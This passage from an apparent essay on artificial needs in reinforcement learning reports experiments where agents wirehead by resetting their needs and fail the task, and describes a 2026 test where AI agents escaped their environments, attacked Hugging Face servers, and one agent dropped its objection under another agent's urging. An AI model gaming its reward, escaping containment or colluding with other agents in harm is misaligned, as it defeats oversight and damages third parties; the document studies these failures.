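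After training, the agent could find the resources and pick the one it needed. To check this, Laurencon and colleagues considered an agent that had run out of one resource and was at its set point for everything else. They mapped the future drive the network predicted at each place in the room and found that it was lower near the missing resource. They offer this as a proof of concept. They did not compare the agent with any other learner, and they warn that learning could be very difficult for a body with many internal quantities.

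### The same task for one learner and for two

Giving each need its own learner can reduce that difficulty. Suppose a simulated animal needs food and water, and a unit of either is worth 1. It can go to a meadow, where it gets 4 units of each, or to a fork in the path, where it can reach 6 units of food or 5 of water, but not both. The meadow is better, with a total value of 8 against at most 6 from the fork.

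A single learner that receives the summed reward makes the right choice and goes to the meadow. It has learned that the meadow brings a reward of 8, and that food, the better choice at the fork, brings 6.

With two learners, one is rewarded only for food and the other only for water. Each forecasts its own reward for every option, and the animal takes the option with the highest total. Both forecast 4 for the meadow, so the meadow's total is again 8. Their forecasts for the fork depend on what they assume the animal will do there. In Q-learning, a standard method, each learner assumes the animal will take the action that is best by that learner's own estimates. The food learner therefore forecasts 6 and the water learner forecasts 5, for a total of 11. The animal goes to the fork, where it can have food or water but not both, and gets 6.

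The learners can avoid this mistake by basing their forecasts on what the animal actually does. If it always eats at the fork, the forecasts there are 6 for food and 0 for water, so the animal chooses the meadow. But these forecasts fail when the animal has eaten its fill and needs only water. It would then do best to go to the fork and drink 5 units, yet the water learner still forecasts 0 because the animal has never drunk there.

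| Design | Needs both: fork, meadow | Animal gets | Needs only water: fork, meadow | Animal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, summed reward | 6, 8 | 8 | 6, 8 | 4 |
| Two learners, each assuming its own best next action | 11, 8 | 6 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| Two learners, each forecasting actual behaviour | 6, 8 | 8 | 0, 4 | 4 |

The right-hand columns show the first choice after the change, before any new learning. With a step size of 0.5, the single learner tries the fork only after two trips to the meadow, which lower its estimate of the meadow's value from 8 to 6 and then to 5. It could adjust sooner if its state included its reserves, as in Laurencon and colleagues' agent, and if it had practised with different combinations of needs.

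Splitting the reward among separate learners, one for each need, is simple only if the drive is a sum with one term per need. If the drive is the straight-line distance between the current state and the set points, hunger changes the reward for drinking, so the learner for water cannot calculate its reward from the water level alone.

### Several selves in one agent

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compared the two designs in simulated worlds where an agent had to keep several bodily quantities near their set points. The standard agent learned from all its needs together, while the modular agent was a collection of subagents, each responsible for one need. The modular agent satisfied its needs much better overall. In grid worlds where each square held some amount of every resource, it reached stable internal levels sooner, explored well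 without special encouragement, and kept its levels steadier after the world changed.

The agent probably explores better because different needs guide it at different times. When water runs low, the next move affects the water subagent's reward the most, so that subagent's forecasts largely determine where the agent goes. The food subagent then learns about places it would not have chosen. A single learner can more easily settle on one fairly good place and learn little about the rest. Separate forecasts should also help when the world changes. If the pool dries up, the agent has to correct its water forecasts but can keep what it has learned about food.

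Separate Q-learners can make the mistake at the fork, but in these simulations their advantages evidently outweighed it. With unlimited practice, a single learner would collect at least as much summed reward as any collection of subagents, because it learns to maximise that sum. The results therefore show that separate learners can be quicker and more adaptable. They do not settle the dispute over whether one number can express all of an agent's goals, since an agent can have one overall goal and still learn about its parts separately.

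### Changing the weights instead of relearning

Millidge and colleagues applied Reward Bases, their model that weights forecasts by need, to the rats that rushed to a salt lever the first time they lacked salt.

Suppose the model predicts 1 unit of salt after the salt lever appears. In a normal rat, salt has a weight of −1, so the lever has a value of −1 and the rat avoids it. When the rat runs short of salt, the weight and the lever's value both change to 1, before the rat has tasted any salt in its new state.

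The salt experiment is an easy case for this method because the salt followed the lever whatever the rat did. When the outcome depends on later choices, new weights may not be enough, because the forecasts describe how the animal behaved under its old needs. In the last row of the table, multiplying a forecast of 0 by a strong thirst still gives 0. The method also requires the model to have kept a forecast of salt while salt was only disgusting. To build an artificial agent that adjusts in this way, a designer has to decide beforehand which kinds of outcome it should track.

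### An action that resets the needs

Engineers sometimes add artificial needs to help an agent learn a task in which success is rare. Metoyer (2026) did this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent gets no reward from the task until it reaches the goal, when it gets close to 1 if it was quick.

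Metoyer gave the agent three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent relieves it. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent learned from one reward, the sum of the task reward and any fall in drive. Its learning algorithm was PPO, which makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected.

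All 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the task reward. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agents for useful events, such as picking up the key. Agents whose needs did not grow back learned about as quickly, so the regrowth added no measurable benefit.

Metoyer then let the agents use a seventh action to set all three needs to zero at once. An agent could now wirehead, collecting reward by changing the needs from which its reward was computed. Across four settings, only 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. In a second task, KeyCorridor, none of 20 agents learned with the reset, compared with all 20 without it. In the DoorKey setting where 11 of 20 agents had succeeded with no needs, only 1 of 20 succeeded with needs they could reset.

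### Why a cap on relief did not help

The agents were not choosing the most rewarding behaviour available. Because the reward for a need is a fall in drive, the rises and falls within an episode largely cancel, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's discounted sum. Total relief cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent presses. An agent that reaches the goal can collect relief as well as the task reward. In each of 200 DoorKey layouts, Metoyer found a successful route worth at least 1.46 after discounting, about twice that limit of 0.75. The best routes included one or two resets on the way to the goal.

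The trained agents collected only about 0.69 to 0.72 in reward, nearly all of it from relief. A cap limits how much reward an agent can get from a shortcut, but it doesn't help the agent discover that something else yields more. An agent that chooses among seven actions at random presses reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs hardly have time to grow. It probably collects most of the available relief before it has learned anything. The resets also remove the guidance the needs were meant to provide. Picking up the key normally relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.25, but just after a reset it gives almost none.

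Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent rewards for pressing also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 27,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, 7 partly learned the task and then lost it, while the other 70 never learned to reach the goal.

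These agents acted almost at random. They pressed reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14 per cent by chance. This differs from the usual picture of wireheading, in which an addicted agent does little except press.

Agents could also get stuck without the reset. When the needs grew fast enough to go from empty to full in 30 steps, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents kept picking up and dropping the key, which repeatedly relieved one need. When the needs grew even faster, agents that did this left the other two needs close to their maximum and finished with a negative total. Only one of 80 KeyCorridor agents was still picking up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it solved the task anyway.

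### What a small cost per press changed

Metoyer next penalized the agents for each reset. With no penalty, 1 of 20 agents learned DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, 3 did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did.

The size of the needs helps explain the jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. With no penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. Each need grew by 1/160 per step, so it could rise from 0 to 0.1 in that time, and pressing then brought a relief of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. At that pace, a press with a penalty of 0.01 still gains 0.02, but one with a penalty of 0.1 loses 0.07. With the larger penalty, the agent has to wait longer between presses or relieve its needs another way, and picking up the key becomes useful again.

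Metoyer had calculated, for a smaller and simpler grid, that the best possible agent would stop pressing reset once the penalty passed about 0.011. He still expected the real learners to keep pressing it at a penalty of 0.1, and predicted that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. The penalty worked better than he predicted, though learning was slower than with no reset action. But a designer can penalize a shortcut only after finding it, and a real system may not have a single button to penalize.

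Metoyer tested only agents with a summed reward. An agent with a separate forecast for each need could at least distinguish relief from progress in the task, and might learn that pressing the reset brings it no closer to the goal. But the learner for each need would still attribute relief to the reset, so separate learners alone would not remove the incentive to press it.

### Needs found by search

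Metoyer designed those three needs by hand, which leaves open whether selection would have found safer ones. Metoyer (2026) searched for needs automatically in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Each candidate had four needs, which the agent could affect by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or changing a door or box. Three numbers described each need: its weight in the drive, how much one event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. One search sampled mostly near its best candidates, while another drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates and trained agents with every one on DoorKey and a second task.

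Metoyer then tested the winners on a harder version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used. The second column of the table gives the share of episodes in which the agents succeeded, averaged over all of training.

| Reward added to the task reward | Average success | Agents that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
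| Winner of the concentrated search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Needs designed by hand, with the key and locked door specified | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The needs found by search also helped on tasks that weren't used to select them, but telling the agent which events mattered helped more. The winner of the concentrated search rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box in each episode, and only its need for new views grows back. The harder task has several doors, so the agent may use up its door need on the wrong one, whereas the hand-designed need keeps growing until the locked door opens. Metoyer offers this as a possible explanation for the hand-designed needs' advantage but did not test it. On one of the tasks used in the search, where the hand-designed needs responded to any pickup or door, the needs found by search did better, at 0.349 against 0.073.

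The searched needs did not protect agents from the reset action. On DoorKey, 20 of 20 agents learned the task without the action, but only 4 of 20 learned it with the action. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no needs. The search never tested candidates in a world with a reset action, so it could not select needs for their ability to withstand one. Evolution has the same limitation. A taste for sweetness that served animals well among fruit does not protect them from saccharin. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the worlds where designers select rewards, but this would not address shortcuts that nobody foresaw.

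### A few wants and a much larger system

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that needs could make powerful AI systems safer. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system in the brain, and that AI developers should learn from this. He begins with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their separate environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another agent urged it on.

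Zador says that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere inside it, and it cares if that fact changes what it does. *What AI can learn from hunger* describes the training that makes language models helpful and harmless as an easily removed final veneer over what they learned from text.

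The experiments with artificial needs support part of this argument by showing that a small part of a system can redirect a larger one. A few gaps between internal levels and set points were enough to direct all the movements of Laurencon and colleagues' agent. In Reward Bases, changing one weight can make the model approach a lever it had avoided, without altering anything it has learned about the world.

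Metoyer's results are a problem for the claim that such control is durable. By Zador's definition, the agents cared about their needs. In one setting they pressed reset on 6 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 27 per cent when the needs grew four times as fast. The needs influenced behaviour throughout, but the agents no longer had to do anything useful to relieve them. Needs can therefore keep controlling a system's behaviour without producing the outcomes for which a designer chose them.

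Animals are partly protected against quieting a need signal without meeting the need, because most of their needs depend on physical quantities. A thirsty mouse cannot easily dilute its blood without taking in water, whereas an artificial need may be just a number in a computer's memory. The late dopamine signal also lets mice learn from a drink's effect on the body after its taste has gone. But this protection is incomplete, and Allen and colleagues' mice kept pressing a lever that paused the artificial activation of their thirst neurons but brought no water.

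A more capable learner might avoid the failure that Metoyer found, because it could work out that reaching the goal gives more reward than pressing reset. But the best behaviour under that reward still included one or two resets. If the task gave less reward than the shortcut, or relief had no cap, better reasoning would lead the system to the shortcut more reliably. Wants that control a larger system therefore need protection against shortcuts that the system could discover.

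In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador also suggests that domestication could inspire ways to align AI with human interests, since people have used it to harness social animals' instincts to cooperate and sometimes act selflessly. Selection has shaped dogs' social wants to suit people, but breeders can select only on behaviour that their animals have had a chance to show, and Metoyer's search has the same limit.

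*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a design close to Zador's, with a drive component separate from a general reasoner. The design's alignment depends on the drive's signals continuing to correspond to outcomes that benefit the user, and the reset action broke this kind of correspondence. The paper's experiment tests only whether adaptive drive can emerge in a component without general reasoning or a supplied objective. Because that component is not connected to a reasoner, the experiment cannot show whether a few drives would keep control of a system able to study and change them.
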